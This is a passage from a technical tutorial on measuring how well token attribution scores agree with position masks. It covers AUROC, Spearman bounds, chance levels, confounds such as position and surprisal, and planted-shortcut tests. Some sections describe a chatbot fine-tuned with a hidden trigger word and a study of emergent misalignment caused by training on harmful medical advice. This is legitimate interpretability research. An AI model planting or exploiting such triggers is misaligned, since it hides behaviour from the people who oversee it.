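| Position mask | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen marked token scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one, with ties counted as half. If two of ten tokens are marked and they rank first and fourth by score, the first-ranked token outscores all eight unmarked tokens and the fourth-ranked token outscores six. The marked token therefore scores higher in 14 of the 16 possible pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.875.

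To compute average precision, we go down the ranking and, at each marked token, take the precision, which is the share of tokens so far that are marked. We then average these values. If the two marked tokens rank first and fourth, the precisions are 1/1 and 2/4, so the average precision is 0.75.

Precision@k is the share of the $k$ highest-scoring tokens that are marked. Researchers often set $k$ to the number of marked tokens, which works well for planted tokens because the experimenter knows how many there are. Precision@2 is 0.5 here.

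Mean rank is how far down the ranking we have to go to find every marked token, averaged over texts. In this text, we have to go down to rank 4. The name could also mean the average of the marked tokens' ranks, which would be 2.5 here, so readers need to know which definition a paper uses.

The Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation computed on ranks instead of values, with tied values each given the average of the ranks they occupy. It runs from −1 to 1, and in this example it is 0.52.

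The share of score mass is the sum of the scores on marked tokens divided by the sum of all the scores. The scores can't be negative, so researchers either drop negative scores or take absolute values. In the Martha sentence, "pictures" had 0.52 of the total. The share of score mass is the only one of the six statistics that uses the size of the scores, so the other five would have been the same if "pictures" had scored barely higher than "Martha".

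AUROC treats all places in the ranking alike, while average precision gives more weight to the top. If the marked tokens came second and third instead of first and fourth, AUROC would still be 0.875, but average precision would fall from 0.75 to 0.58. The difference can be much larger in long texts. If a text has 1,000 tokens and the ten marked ones rank 51st to 60th, each outscores 940 of the 990 unmarked tokens, so AUROC is 0.95. But average precision is only 0.10, and precision@10 is 0.

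The *ferret* library has two more statistics that require a cut-off. Attanasio and colleagues select the $K$ tokens with the highest positive scores, where $K$ is the average length of the human rationales in the dataset. Intersection-over-union is the number of tokens in both the selection and the rationale, divided by the number in either. The F1 score combines precision with recall, the share of marked tokens that were selected. With $K=2$, the ten-token text has an intersection-over-union of 0.33 and an F1 score of 0.5. Because $K$ is the same for every text, a text with only one marked token can't reach 1 on either statistic, however good the attribution scores are.

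### Spearman correlation and the number of marked tokens

If the two marked tokens had had the two highest scores, the ranking would have been perfect, but the Spearman correlation would have been only 0.70. It couldn't have reached 1 because the scores have ten different ranks and the mask has only two values.

We can find the limit by writing the Spearman correlation in terms of AUROC. Suppose a text has $n_1$ marked and $n_0$ unmarked tokens, with $n=n_1+n_0$ and no tied scores. We rank the scores from 1 (lowest) to $n$ (highest). A correlation stays the same when we shift or stretch one of the lists, so we can use the mask's 0s and 1s instead of their tied ranks.

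Write $\bar R_1$ and $\bar R_0$ for the average ranks of the marked and unmarked tokens. The correlation between a list of 0s and 1s and any other list is the difference between the two group averages, multiplied by the standard deviation of the 0s and 1s and divided by that of the other list:

$$\rho=(\bar R_1-\bar R_0)\cdot\frac{\sqrt{n_1n_0}/n}{\sqrt{(n^2-1)/12}}$$

A token's rank is one more than the number of tokens it outscores. Let $A$ be the AUROC. On average, a marked token outscores $A\,n_0$ unmarked tokens and $(n_1-1)/2$ of the other marked ones, and the same reasoning works for unmarked tokens:

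$$\bar R_1=1+A\,n_0+\frac{n_1-1}{2}\qquad \bar R_0=1+(1-A)\,n_1+\frac{n_0-1}{2}$$

Subtracting one from the other leaves $\frac{n}{2}(2A-1)$. Putting this into the first formula gives

$$\rho=(2A-1)\sqrt{\frac{3\,n_1n_0}{n^2-1}}$$

In the ten-token example, $2A-1$ is 0.75 and the square root is 0.70, and their product is 0.52.

The first factor measures how well the scores separate marked from unmarked tokens. The square root depends only on the total number of tokens and the number marked, and it is the highest value the Spearman correlation can reach.

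| Marked tokens | Spearman correlation for a perfect ranking |
|---|---|
| 50 of 100 | 0.87 |
| 5 of 100 | 0.38 |
| 10 of 1,000 | 0.17 |

Researchers therefore can't directly compare correlations from prompts with different shares of marked tokens. A correlation of 0.35 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.96 if 5 of 100 tokens are marked, but only 0.70 if 50 are. On a prompt of 1,000 tokens with ten marked, the highest possible correlation is 0.17, which many readers would call weak.

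Comparing methods or layers avoids this problem if the prompts and masks stay the same, because the square root is then the same too. For other comparisons, researchers can report AUROC or divide each coefficient by its maximum, which gives $2A-1$.

### What chance looks like

Each statistic also has its own chance level, the average it would have if the scores were unrelated to the mask. For the ten-token text, the values are:

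| Statistic | Example | Chance | Perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.875 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Average precision | 0.75 | 0.37 | 1 |
| Precision@2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Mean rank | 4 | 7.3 | 2 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.52 | 0 | 0.70 |

For AUROC and the Spearman correlation, the chance level is the same for every text. For precision@k and the share of score mass, it equals the share of tokens that are marked. One token in eight is marked, so the 0.52 for "pictures" is over four times the chance level.

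Researchers often take the share of marked tokens as the chance level for average precision too. This is a good approximation for long texts with many marked tokens, but it is too low for short ones. The exact value is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left[H_n+\frac{n_1-1}{n-1}\,(n-H_n)\right],\qquad H_n=1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1n$$

When two of ten tokens are marked, the average precision expected by chance is 0.37, not the 0.2 given by the fraction of tokens marked. For the Martha sentence, where an eighth of the tokens are marked, it is 0.34, so a method with an average precision of 0.34 on such sentences does no better than chance.

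Scores on a single text can also beat chance by luck. Two marked tokens can occupy ten ranks in 45 ways, and four of these give an AUROC of at least 0.875, so random scores would do at least as well as the example about 9% of the time.

An AUROC below 0.5 means that marked tokens tend to score lower than unmarked ones. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, trained a transformer to classify sentences from film reviews and compared six attribution methods with masks based on human annotations of phrases. On a scale where 50 is chance, gradient × input scored 50.7, attention weights in the top layer 35.6 and attention rollout 27.9. Reversing rollout's ranking would have given 72.1, well above the best method's 59.0, although nobody would use the reversed ranking as an explanation. A result so far below chance suggests that something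 other than sentiment systematically affected rollout's scores.

When chance is hard to calculate, researchers can simulate it. In *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation*, Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues (2023) used F1 scores to evaluate their methods for finding words in French translations that depended on earlier sentences. The chance level of F1 depends on how many words are marked and how many the method selects. They compared their methods with a baseline that picked words at random, at the rate marked words occurred in each dataset.

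### Graded scores instead of a mask

The formula linking Spearman correlation to AUROC applies only when one list consists of 0s and 1s. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (Popovič and Färber, 2026) compares token scores with graded values, so its low correlations need a different explanation.

Popovič and Färber studied four models from the Llama and Qwen families on sentences that relate two things, such as a bridge and the river it crosses. They trained a probe, a simple linear classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to identify which of 16 relations a sentence expressed. The probe's input came from attention heads, which add up contributions from earlier tokens, so its decision could be split into a score for each token. They point out that these scores explain the probe's decision and not what the language model computes.

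They suspected that the probe might just be spotting telltale words. To test this, they gave each token a lexical score that was high if the token was typical of the relation's training examples and unusual in those of other relations. They then computed the Spearman correlation between the lexical and attribution scores within each prompt. The average correlation for each of the four models was between 0.095 and 0.115.

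Ties can lower the maximum here too. If only one list has ties, the highest possible correlation is

$$\sqrt{1-\frac{\sum (t^3-t)}{n^3-n}}$$

where each $t$ is the number of tokens in one tied group. With two groups, of sizes $n_1$ and $n_0$, this becomes the square root in the earlier formula. Suppose that 80% of the tokens in a long prompt had the same lexical score and the rest were all different. The maximum would still be 0.70, so ties are very unlikely to account for correlations near 0.1.

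The prompts might partly explain the low correlation. Each contained the sentence twice, first with blanks and then as completed by the model up to the point where the probe was applied. A lexical score belongs to a word, so both copies of "crosses" would get the same score. If the probe relied mainly on the second copy, the correlation would be lower even though the probe depended on the word.

Popovič and Färber also measured how much of the positive score mass fell on tokens with positive lexical scores. This share was 0.475 to 0.491, which they call substantial. But if about half of the tokens had positive lexical scores, it would be no better than chance, and the table of results doesn't give that proportion. Among the probe's mistakes, only 5.3% to 7.7% had both a correlation of at least 0.30 and at least half of the score mass on tokens with positive lexical scores. Telltale words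 therefore probably explain few of the errors, though the percentages depend on the cut-offs.

Noise can also keep a correlation from reaching 1. In *RIFT*, Jin, Dong and Li (2026) tested a method that scores each token by the strongest single route from it to the answer through the model's attention weights. They compared the scores with the effect of replacing each token with a random alternative, rather than with a mask. The effects of two different replacements of the same token correlated at only 0.59 to 0.71. The method's scores correlated with the effects of one replacement at 0.48 to 0.63, which is 77% to 96% of the correlation between two replacements. No method could be expected to reach 1 on this comparison, so the method did better than its raw correlations suggest. Disagreement between annotators limits correlations with human highlights in the same way.

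### Pooling tokens from different prompts

With many prompts, a researcher can compute the agreement statistic for each prompt and average the results, or combine the tokens from all prompts and compute it once. Combining tokens is riskier because scores from different prompts may be on different scales.

Pooling tokens across prompts can raise AUROC even when the scores don't agree with the mask within any prompt. Suppose two prompts have ten tokens each, with eight marked in the first and two in the second. Within each prompt, the scores are unrelated to the mask and AUROC is 0.5, but every score in the first prompt is higher than every score in the second. Pooling gives ten marked and ten unmarked tokens, or 100 pairs. In 64 of these, the marked token comes from the first prompt and the unmarked token from the second, so the marked token always has the higher score. Across all 100 pairs,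 the marked token scores higher in 80, which gives a pooled AUROC of 0.80.

Pooling can also hide agreement. Suppose the masks are the same and the ranking within each prompt is perfect, but the second prompt has the higher scores. The 64 pairs are now all ranked incorrectly, and the pooled AUROC is 0.36, which is below chance.

Attribution scores differ in scale between prompts. Integrated gradients add up to the change in the output, so if the logit rises by 3 on one prompt and by 0.3 on another, the scores on the first will be about ten times as large. If the scores of each prompt are rescaled to sum to one, the average score depends on length: it is 0.1 in a text of ten tokens and 0.001 in a text of 1,000. If annotators also mark a larger share of the tokens in short texts, the pooled scores will agree with the mask for that reason alone. Computing the statistic within each prompt avoids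 both problems.

### Position, frequency and surprisal

Scores may also agree with a mask within a single prompt because both are related to something else, such as token position. If the important facts usually come early in a prompt, any method that gives higher scores to early tokens will match the mask.

Some attribution methods mostly measure a token's position. Jin and colleagues tested attention flow, which treats attention weights as the capacities of pipes between layers and scores a token by how much could flow from it to the answer. In three Qwen3 models, attention flow ranked the tokens they tested exactly from earliest to latest in 383 of 384 prompts, because an earlier token in a GPT-style model has more routes to the answer. In a model with 28 layers, there are 28 routes from the token just before the answer position and about $3\times10^{27}$ from a token 100 places back.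 Methods that add up all routes mostly measure the number of routes.

A simple precaution is to score tokens by position alone and measure how well those scores agree with the mask. Jin and colleagues used distance from the answer as one of the baselines for their method.

Gradient methods can also favour certain positions. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained BERT and its newer relative ModernBERT on meaningless sequences of 20 tokens with random labels. One set of sequences consisted only of full stops and commas. Because the labels were unrelated to any token or position, they expected an unbiased method to give each position the highest score equally often. But on ModernBERT, the plain gradient strongly favoured the first token. Integrated gradients were more evenly spread over positions but favoured full stops over commas.

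To rule out noise, Kamp and colleagues ran a thousand simulations of ten models whose top-scoring tokens fell at random positions, and measured how much the ten sets of positions differed in each simulation. The sets from real models differed significantly more than the simulated ones for every combination of model, method and dataset, so each trained model had positional biases that chance could not explain. But the attribution methods may not have been wrong, because a model trained on random labels may really come to depend on its first token, and a high score there would then be faithful.

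Word frequency causes a similar problem. Annotators rarely highlight "the" or "of", so human masks tend to mark rarer words, and a method that gives rare words high scores will agree with those masks whether or not the model relies on those words. Unlike word frequency, surprisal takes context into account. It is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability a language model gave the token given the text before it.

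*TAME* (Masud and Parvez, 2026) gives an example of how closely scores can follow surprisal. It studies emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave harmfully on unrelated questions. The training examples were answers containing incorrect medical advice. Each score measured how much the training had raised the log-probability of a token in those answers, so the scores were not input attributions.

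$$s_i=\log p_{\text{after}}-\log p_{\text{before}}$$

Over 409,330 tokens, the scores for a Llama model had a correlation of 0.68 with surprisal under the original model. Some of this correlation follows from the definitions, because surprisal is $-\log p_{\text{before}}$ and the score contains the same term. A token with a probability of 0.99 can gain at most 0.01 in log probability, while a token with a probability of 0.01 can gain up to 4.6. Almost any group of unexpected words will therefore seem important, although the scores may also reflect more than surprisal.

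Masud and Parvez examined words that express unwarranted certainty, such as "completely" and "perfectly". These words' share of the highest-scoring tokens was 2.4 times their usual share in Llama and 2.6 times in Qwen. To control for surprisal, Masud and Parvez divided the tokens into five groups by surprisal and repeated the comparison within each. The median ratio was then 1.86 for Llama but only 1.10 for Qwen, so surprisal explained most of the effect in Qwen but not in Llama.

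They also checked for the pooling problem by subtracting each answer's average score from its tokens' scores. This lowered the median for Llama to 1.49, which suggests that differences in average score between answers accounted for part of the effect.

Differences in token type can also distort comparisons between layers. *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade As Depth Specialization* (2026) examines experiments that disturb early or late layers and compare the resulting loss of accuracy on two collections of text. Pooled accuracy averages over words, numbers, punctuation and bare spaces. If the two collections contain these in different proportions, a difference between tokens can look like a difference between layers.

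### Partial correlation and matched tokens

Partial correlation estimates how strongly scores and mask would correlate if a third variable, such as surprisal, had no linear relation to either. Write $s$ for the scores, $m$ for the mask and $z$ for the third variable:

$$\rho_{sm\cdot z}=\frac{\rho_{sm}-\rho_{sz}\,\rho_{mz}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{sz}^2)(1-\rho_{mz}^2)}}$$

Suppose the scores correlate at 0.25 with the mask and at 0.68 with surprisal, and the mask correlates at 0.3 with surprisal. Controlling for surprisal, the correlation between the scores and the mask falls to 0.07, so surprisal could account for most of the agreement.

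With Spearman correlations, the formula removes only relationships that are roughly linear in the ranks. If a method gives higher scores to tokens at both ends of a text, its scores would have almost no correlation with position, so the formula would leave this bias in place. Dividing tokens into groups, as Masud and Parvez did, works for relationships of any shape but needs enough tokens in each group.

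Both approaches can also remove too much. An unexpected word usually carries more information than a predictable one, so a model may rely on it more. If we control for surprisal, we subtract some of that reliance along with the bias. A partial correlation near zero therefore shows that surprisal could explain the agreement, but it doesn't show that the model ignores the marked tokens.

Another remedy is to compare each marked token with an unmarked one from the same prompt that is similar in position, frequency and type. The statistic is the share of pairs in which the marked token scores higher, and chance is 0.5. In the Martha sentence, "Martha" is a natural match for "pictures" because both are nouns before the gap and differ only in number. Comparing these two is a much harder test than comparing "pictures" with "of".

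Researchers who write their own prompts can include irrelevant tokens that resemble the relevant ones. In one of Jin and colleagues' tasks, the prompt lists records such as "river: M" and asks for one key's letter. The tokens they scored included words from other records, which look just like the relevant one.

A random comparison set should match the highest-scoring tokens in more than number. Masud and Parvez trained new models on the medical answers but left the highest-scoring 40% of tokens out of the training objective. In the Llama version, the share of misaligned answers fell from 8.6% to 0.4%, compared with 8.0% when a random 40% was left out. The highest-scoring tokens were also more surprising, so omitting them removed more of the training signal, and the difference may not show that the scores had found the harmful tokens. Masud and Parvez acknowledge this and leave a comparison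 matched on surprisal to future work.

### Shifting the mask

To test whether agreement is better than chance, researchers can move the 1s in the mask at random many times and count how often the agreement is at least as good as with the original mask. The simplest way is to shuffle the mask. However, marked tokens are usually next to each other, since annotators highlight phrases and tokenizers split words into pieces, and neighbouring tokens tend to have similar scores. Shuffling scatters the 1s and treats each as a separate piece of evidence.

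For example, suppose that 100 tokens fall into 20 groups of five, that all tokens in a group have the same score, and that the ten marked tokens make up two of the groups. If we shuffle individual tokens, the AUROC varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.10, so a result of 0.70 seems to be two standard deviations above chance. Shuffling whole groups instead raises the standard deviation to 0.22, which puts the same result less than one standard deviation above chance.

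A better test shifts the whole mask a random number of places along the text, wrapping any 1s that pass the end around to the beginning. This keeps the 1s together and leaves the scores in place. The test isn't very informative for one short text. The Martha sentence has only eight possible shifts, so a random one puts the 1 on the highest score one time in eight. With many prompts, researchers can shift each prompt's mask by a different random amount, average the agreement over all the prompts, and repeat this thousands of times.

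Shifting the mask doesn't control for position bias. If every mask marks the opening sentence and attention flow ranks tokens from earliest to latest, nearly every shift will lower the agreement and the result will look highly significant. Swapping masks between prompts of the same length and layout is a better test, because the 1s stay in typical positions but no longer mark the right words.

### Prompts as the independent units

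Tokens from the same prompt aren't independent observations. They share a subject, a writer and an output, and context mixing spreads information between their hidden states. Researchers should therefore treat each prompt as one observation when they estimate uncertainty.

An average correlation of 0.02 across 100 prompts of 200 tokens each would be nearly three standard errors from zero if all 20,000 tokens were independent. But if the correlation varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error of the average is 0.02, so the result is only one standard error from zero and could easily be chance.

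Jin and colleagues computed a Spearman correlation for each prompt and averaged the correlations. They obtained confidence intervals by bootstrapping, drawing prompts at random with replacement and recomputing the average 10,000 times. Because prompts can depend on one another, for example when several questions are about the same passage, they used at most one question from each Wikipedia paragraph.

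The choice of unit can greatly change the width of an interval. Masud and Parvez judged each of their trained models on 100 answers to each of eight questions. After ordinary training, 8.6% of the answers were misaligned. They resampled the questions first and then the answers within each question, which gave an interval of 3.0% to 14.9%. Treating the 800 answers as independent would have given roughly 6.7% to 10.6%.

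Neither kind of interval covers differences between training runs. Kamp and colleagues trained ten copies of each model from different random starting points, and the copies differed in their preferences for positions. Masud and Parvez trained only one model per condition, so they describe their reductions in misalignment as estimates from single runs.

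## The view that a verified mask makes agreement good evidence

A poor match between attribution scores and a position mask can be due to the model or to the attribution method. If a separate experiment has already shown that the model needs the marked tokens, any disagreement is the method's failure, and a method that ranks those tokens at the top is right. When a method does this consistently across tests, researchers have good reason to believe its scores on similar models and texts, where nobody knows in advance which tokens matter.

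We treat measuring instruments similarly. If a thermometer reads correctly in melting ice and boiling water, we trust it in bath water. The argument is weaker for attribution methods because it is harder to say which texts and models count as similar.

Without a case where the cause is known, even a failed test is hard to interpret. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) raises this problem for scores given to a language model's internal features rather than to tokens. A correlation near zero between the scores and the effects of intervening on the features could mean that the scores are unfaithful, or that the experiment can't detect faithfulness. The paper proposes taking sentences with exactly one word from a list of sentiment words and deleting that word, so that the cause of the change is known. If a sentence had two such words, the remaining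 one would still carry the sentiment.

### Planting a rule in the training data

Bastings and colleagues created known cases by planting made-up tokens, written here as #0 and #1, in classifiers' training texts. They used three rules, which they call shortcuts.

| Shortcut | Rule | Marked tokens per text |
|---|---|---|
| Single token | #0 means label 0, and #1 means label 1 | 1 |
| Token in context | The same, but only if a third planted token is also in the text | 2 |
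| Ordered pair | #0 before #1 means label 0, and #1 before #0 means label 1 | 2 |

The two-token rules imitate cues in real text. For example, in a review that ends "3 out of 10", the "3" isn't a bad sign on its own, and word order matters.

They planted each shortcut in three datasets: single sentences from film reviews (about 20 tokens each), full film reviews (about ten times as long) and Wikipedia comments, 9% of which were toxic. For each of the nine combinations of shortcut and dataset, they trained a BERT classifier and an LSTM, a type of recurrent network.

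To make each synthetic example, they randomly chose a text and a version of the shortcut, inserted the shortcut's tokens at random positions and changed the label to fit the rule. These examples made each dataset 20% larger. For the two-token rules, they also inserted just one of the tokens into some ordinary texts and left the labels unchanged, so that a single token would not be a reliable cue.

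### Checking that the classifiers used the rule

Bastings and colleagues then tested each classifier on new texts that all contained the shortcut. The lowest accuracy was 99.7% for BERT and 99.8% for the LSTM. Classifiers of the same design, trained on the original data without the shortcut, scored at chance (50%) on the same texts.

The 50% accuracy shows that the ordinary words in these texts did not help predict the label, so a classifier that got nearly all of the texts right must have used the planted tokens. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 percentage points on average, so the classifiers had also learned the original task.

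A classifier might still have learned to ignore one of the tokens. If it had recognised only #1 and judged every other text by its ordinary words, it would have been right on all the texts with #1 and about half of those with #0, an accuracy of about 75%. The observed accuracy of 99.7% rules this out, so the mask for the single-token shortcut is about as reliable as a mask can be.

The evidence is weaker for the two-token shortcuts. Every test text for the token-in-context rule contained the third token, so a classifier that used only #0 and #1 would also have scored 100%. A classifier that responded only to the first token of an ordered pair would have scored 100% too. The lone tokens in the training data should have discouraged both behaviors, but neither accuracy check tests for them. Measuring accuracy on texts with a lone token would.

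### The same classifier, very different scores

Using the masks, Bastings and colleagues measured precision@k, with k set to the number of marked tokens. The table gives the lowest and highest precision across the nine combinations. The integrated gradients results are for logits. LIME replaced removed words with the unknown-word token.

| Method and setting | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 |
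| Gradient, mean | 0.34–0.46 | 0.20–0.60 |
| Gradient × input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–1.00 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.29–0.59 | 0.67–1.00 |
| Integrated gradients, padding baseline | 0.14–0.79 | 0.67–1.00 |
| Integrated gradients, [MASK] baseline (unknown-word token for the LSTM) | 0.47–0.99 | 0.71–1.00 |
| LIME, 100 altered copies | 0.44–0.91 | 0.50–0.98 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 0.59–1.00 | 0.66–1.00 |

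On BERT, the L2 norm of the gradient reached at least 0.99 in seven of the nine combinations. Its lowest value, 0.87, was for the token-in-context rule in full film reviews. The L1 norm did equally well.

Other methods often missed tokens that BERT certainly used. In the single sentences with one planted token, gradient × input ranked that token first only 29% of the time, while the L2 norm did so 99% of the time on the same classifier and texts. If the token had been a natural word, a researcher using only gradient × input would probably have concluded that BERT usually relied on something else. So a low agreement score can't show that a model doesn't rely on the marked tokens unless the method has already been shown to find such tokens.

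A rate of 29% is far above chance, which is about 5% for one marked token in a 20-token sentence. But a developer who looks at the highest-scoring word would still be misled in about seven sentences out of ten.

This may have happened in published work. Bastings and colleagues mention a study in which Pezeshkpour and colleagues looked for single-token shortcuts in film-review sentences and found them only 12–13% of the time. Bastings and colleagues attribute the low rate to the study's settings, which averaged the gradient's entries instead of taking a norm.

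For the Wikipedia comments, the L2 norm ranked the planted tokens as high as possible, with mean ranks of 1, 2 and 2 for the three shortcuts. Using the mean with logits gave mean ranks of 48, 70 and 72, even though precision was above 0.4, so the planted tokens must often have been either at the top of the ranking or far down it. This could happen if the mean was usually large in magnitude but its sign was close to random, because a large negative score puts a token near the bottom. If so, taking absolute values would have prevented many of these low rankings.

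Different methods worked best for the LSTM. Gradient × input found every planted token in all three datasets with the single-token shortcut. The L2 norm had a precision of only about 0.5 for the two-token shortcuts, usually because it ranked one token highly and the other much lower. Bastings and colleagues guess that gradients are less noisy in BERT because its residual connections add each layer's input to its output. Another possibility, which the accuracy checks can't confirm or rule out, is that the LSTM relied mainly on one of the two tokens. In that case, the L2 norm ranked them correctly and the mask was wrong.

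### Which settings mattered

The results of integrated gradients on BERT depended heavily on the baseline. For single planted tokens in short sentences, precision was 0.29 with a baseline of zeros, 0.71 with [MASK] tokens and 0.79 with padding tokens. Padding's advantage did not hold for ordered pairs in the same sentences, where its precision fell to 0.14 while that of [MASK] stayed at 0.71.

Integrated gradients was also the only gradient method whose results depended much on whether the output was a logit or a probability. With the [MASK] baseline, precision on the single-token comments was 0.69 for logits and about 0.27 for probabilities. Increasing the number of points on the path from 100 to 1,000 made little difference. With the zero baseline on BERT, precision was the same as for gradient × input in all nine combinations, so averaging the gradients did not improve it.

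LIME improved with more altered copies, especially for long texts. On the single-token comments, its precision on BERT rose from 0.67 with 100 copies to 0.98 with 1,000, and 3,000 copies helped only slightly more. Replacing words with the unknown-word token usually worked better than replacing them with [MASK], and deleting them was worse on average. Bastings and colleagues suggest this is because BERT had seen the unknown-word token, but not [MASK], while learning the task.

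Researchers who report only that they used integrated gradients or LIME therefore leave out details that can turn a good result into a bad one.

### Making the original cues useless

Planting a cue that always matches the label doesn't guarantee that a model will use it. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, describe a set of dog and bird pictures in which the background always matched the animal. They found that a model trained on these pictures did well when shown only the background, but also when shown only the animal. Earlier researchers had assumed that such a model must rely on the background alone.

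They solve this problem by making the original labels unreliable before they plant anything. With two classes, they keep each label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise. The expected accuracy of a model that ignores the planted cue is then at most

$$p^*=\max(r,\,1-r)$$

With $r=0.5$, the original content is useless and $p^*$ is 50%, so a model that reliably does better must be using the planted cue. A model could exceed 50% by luck on a finite test set, but only slightly. In the text experiments, accuracy on 1,000 test reviews was above 97%, about 30 standard deviations better than guessing.

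Those experiments used beer reviews with random labels. Zhou and colleagues changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones, then trained a recurrent network with attention. The articles were the only words that helped predict the label, and the model relied almost entirely on them. They made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention, which is barely above chance.

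In a harder version, the articles in one half of each review matched the label and those in the other half did not. When the useful articles were in the first half, one network gave them nearly all of its attention. But over 11 training runs, they received an average of 15.9%, with a standard deviation of 25.7 percentage points. When they were in the second half, they received 12.0% on average, about the same as the useless articles. A researcher who had trained only that one network might have concluded that attention was an excellent guide. This is a reason to be cautious about the results of Bastings and colleagues, because they used a single checkpoint and a single run throughout.

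Zhou and colleagues also tested five methods on photographs of birds that they had altered, for example by adding a watermark or blurring an area. None of the methods consistently gave nearly all of its score to the altered area. SHAP did best, giving the altered area an average of 69% of its score when that area covered 40% of the picture. But the share of score mass is a stricter measure than precision@k, because small scores on thousands of unimportant pixels can lower the share even when the most important pixels rank first.

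The methods were often better at detecting a watermark than its absence, although a model can use either. The problem is worse in text, because a missing word has no position that could receive a score. If a classifier calls a review negative because it doesn't contain "excellent", no position mask can include that evidence.

### Planted words in GPT-style models

Planting shortcuts is still a recommended test for text. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes it as especially useful because many misleading cues are single words or fixed phrases, which researchers can insert and verify. Two studies from 2025 applied the idea to GPT-style models.

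Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, fine-tuned a small, one-billion-parameter Llama chatbot to reply with a single Chinese character whenever a prompt contained the word "Bumfuzzle", and to answer normally otherwise. They made two versions. One kept its general abilities, with about 50% accuracy on a set of school maths problems. They trained the other more aggressively, and its accuracy fell to 8%. Both responded correctly to the trigger word 100% of the time.

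They then compared the score on the trigger with the total of the positive scores.

| Method | Version with normal abilities | Aggressively trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one token at a time | 0.078 | 1.000 |
| Shapley values from random samples | 0.057 | 0.669 |
| LIME | 0.018 | 0.367 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.013 | 0.135 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.006 | 0.040 |

The methods rank in the same order for both versions, which Lee and colleagues take as a sign of consistency. But no method gave the trigger even a tenth of the score in the version with normal abilities, although that version passed the accuracy check just as well. Perfect accuracy seems to show that a model needs a token, but not how large the token's share of the score should be.

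It is also unsurprising that removing tokens ranked first, because Lee and colleagues trained the model to change its answer when the trigger was missing, and that method measures this change. They did not test the gradient norm, the best method for BERT, so their results don't show whether it also works on a chatbot.

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, used a more natural cue. They trained GPT-2 to classify film reviews in which one planted actor's name appeared only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones. About 0.3% of the training reviews contained a planted name. To verify that GPT-2 used the names, they swapped the names in new reviews. GPT-2 classified 84% of positive reviews correctly with the original actor, but only 54% with the "negative" actor. In negative reviews, the "positive" actor lowered accuracy from 70% to 33%.

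This reliance is partial, as it often is in real data. Many positive reviews still got the right label despite the negative name, so a mask value of 1 at the name is correct on average but may be wrong for a particular review. When 1% of the training reviews contained a shortcut, the model misclassified every review with the wrong actor. Researchers can therefore vary how strongly a model relies on a cue, and it would be useful to test whether the scores rise with that reliance.

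Eshuijs and colleagues compared the planted name's score with that of a random name in the same place, rather than with the scores of all the other words, so a method couldn't succeed just by giving names high scores. LIME and a new method of their own separated planted names from random ones better than integrated gradients did. Their method adds up what selected attention heads take from each token, and it needs one forward pass where LIME used 3,000. However, they designed it after studying how GPT-2 processes these names, so it had an advantage on this test.

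In a related test, researchers hide a fact in a long prompt of irrelevant text and ask the model about it. If the model couldn't have known the fact otherwise, a correct answer shows that it used the hidden passage. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that its own method's recall on such a task was 5.67 to 24.33 percentage points higher than that of FlashTrace, a competing method. High recall is only impressive if precision is high too, since a method that highlights a lot of text will also find most of the passage.

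### From planted tokens to ordinary text

Bastings and colleagues draw a fairly narrow conclusion. They recommend the L2 norm to people who use BERT and want to know whether a simple combination of tokens could determine the label. Their evidence supports this well, apart from the lack of repeated runs. They tested only English texts with two possible labels, and they warn that other shortcuts or models of a different size might give different results.

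In their test texts, a planted shortcut alone determines the label. Ordinary text can also differ in this respect. In a real review, "dull" and "wooden" may each be enough for a negative label, and a method that finds a single decisive token may miss both. Success on simple cases doesn't guarantee success on ordinary text. Lee and colleagues also tested small networks whose weights they had set by hand to compute "and" or "or". Integrated gradients matched the expected scores perfectly on these networks but came last on the Llama models.

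Made-up tokens are also conspicuous, so a method that gives high scores to any unfamiliar token would do well on a planted-token test without measuring reliance. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) describes the reverse test, which could expose such a method. It adds nonsense to prompts, keeps only the cases where the model's output stays the same, and checks whether the nonsense gets a score near zero. Running both tests with equally strange tokens would show whether a method responds to a token's effect or only to its strangeness.

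Zhou and colleagues advise developers to do a dry run before they interpret scores from a real model. The developer trains a model that has to use a known cue, then checks that the chosen method highlights it. The dry run should match the real case as closely as possible in type of cue, model and text length. For example, a developer who suspects that an LSTM relies on ratings like "3 out of 10" should plant a cue made of several tokens. On full film reviews, gradient × input found every planted token when the cue was a single token, but its precision was 0.35 under the token-in-context rule.

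## The view that agreement shows plausibility and not reliance

Most position masks come from annotators, and nobody has checked that the model relies on the tokens they marked. On this view, even a perfect match between attribution scores and such a mask shows only that the method picked out words that look right to people. The match could be just as good if the model had used something else.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement. They say people can't tell whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge wouldn't need the explanation. They also object to using correct labels, because an explanation has to work for wrong predictions too. Suppose a classifier calls a hostile review positive. A mask based on a human rationale for "negative" marks the complaints, but faithful scores for "positive"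 should be highest on the tokens that misled the classifier, so they should disagree with the mask.

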